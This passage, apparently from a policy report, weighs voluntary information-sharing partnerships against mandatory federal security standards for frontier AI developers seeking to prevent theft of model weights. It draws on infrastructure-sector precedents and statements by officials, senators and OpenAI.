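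One view is that a partnership is enough for companies with strong motives of their own. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends this approach in an interview described in *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). He said that once the government gets directly involved, it tends "to start to want to adjust the dials", and that this is hard to reverse and would slow innovation. He also said that engineering work on the problem behind the Hugging Face incident had since grown by "an order of magnitude", though more work doesn't necessarily mean better results. Meserole likewise asked Congress in June for more information sharing instead of new mandates.

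The BIOS repair supports them, since computer makers changed their designs without being ordered to. The example of large defense contractors does too, since they had built strong defenses before NSA offered its signatures. Frontier developers have more money than either group and could lose their lead if someone stole their weights.

The other view is that partnerships inform companies but don't make the weak ones invest. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds want mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing. Feith proposes a "security compact" in which developers would get classified intelligence and help vetting staff, but would have to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response. OpenAI also wants governments to require frontier developers to secure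 their systems. In April its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, had stressed connecting to the government's existing information-sharing channels, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's support for requirements goes against its interest in avoiding regulation, although large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

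The infrastructure record supports the second view. Finance and electricity, which have the stronger partnerships, both have security regulators, while most water utilities did not join their ISAC even when membership was cheap or free. A developer's own incentives may also be too weak, because a theft that helped a foreign military could harm the public far more than the developer.

Evidence that mandates work is also limited. Most of the water systems EPA inspected were violating basic requirements, and the Defense Department did not consistently check whether contractors followed its security clauses. Enforcing a rule for AI developers would require inspectors who understood AI systems, and the government has struggled to keep such people.

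How well a voluntary partnership would work depends much on how widely the developers' security varies. If the weakest of the seven is nearly as secure as the best, good warnings may be most of what they need. If one is far behind, warning it about spies will help only if it then pays for better defenses. The outside auditors promised in the September accord could measure the gap by testing all the signatories against the same security standard, then check a year later whether the weakest had improved without being ordered to.
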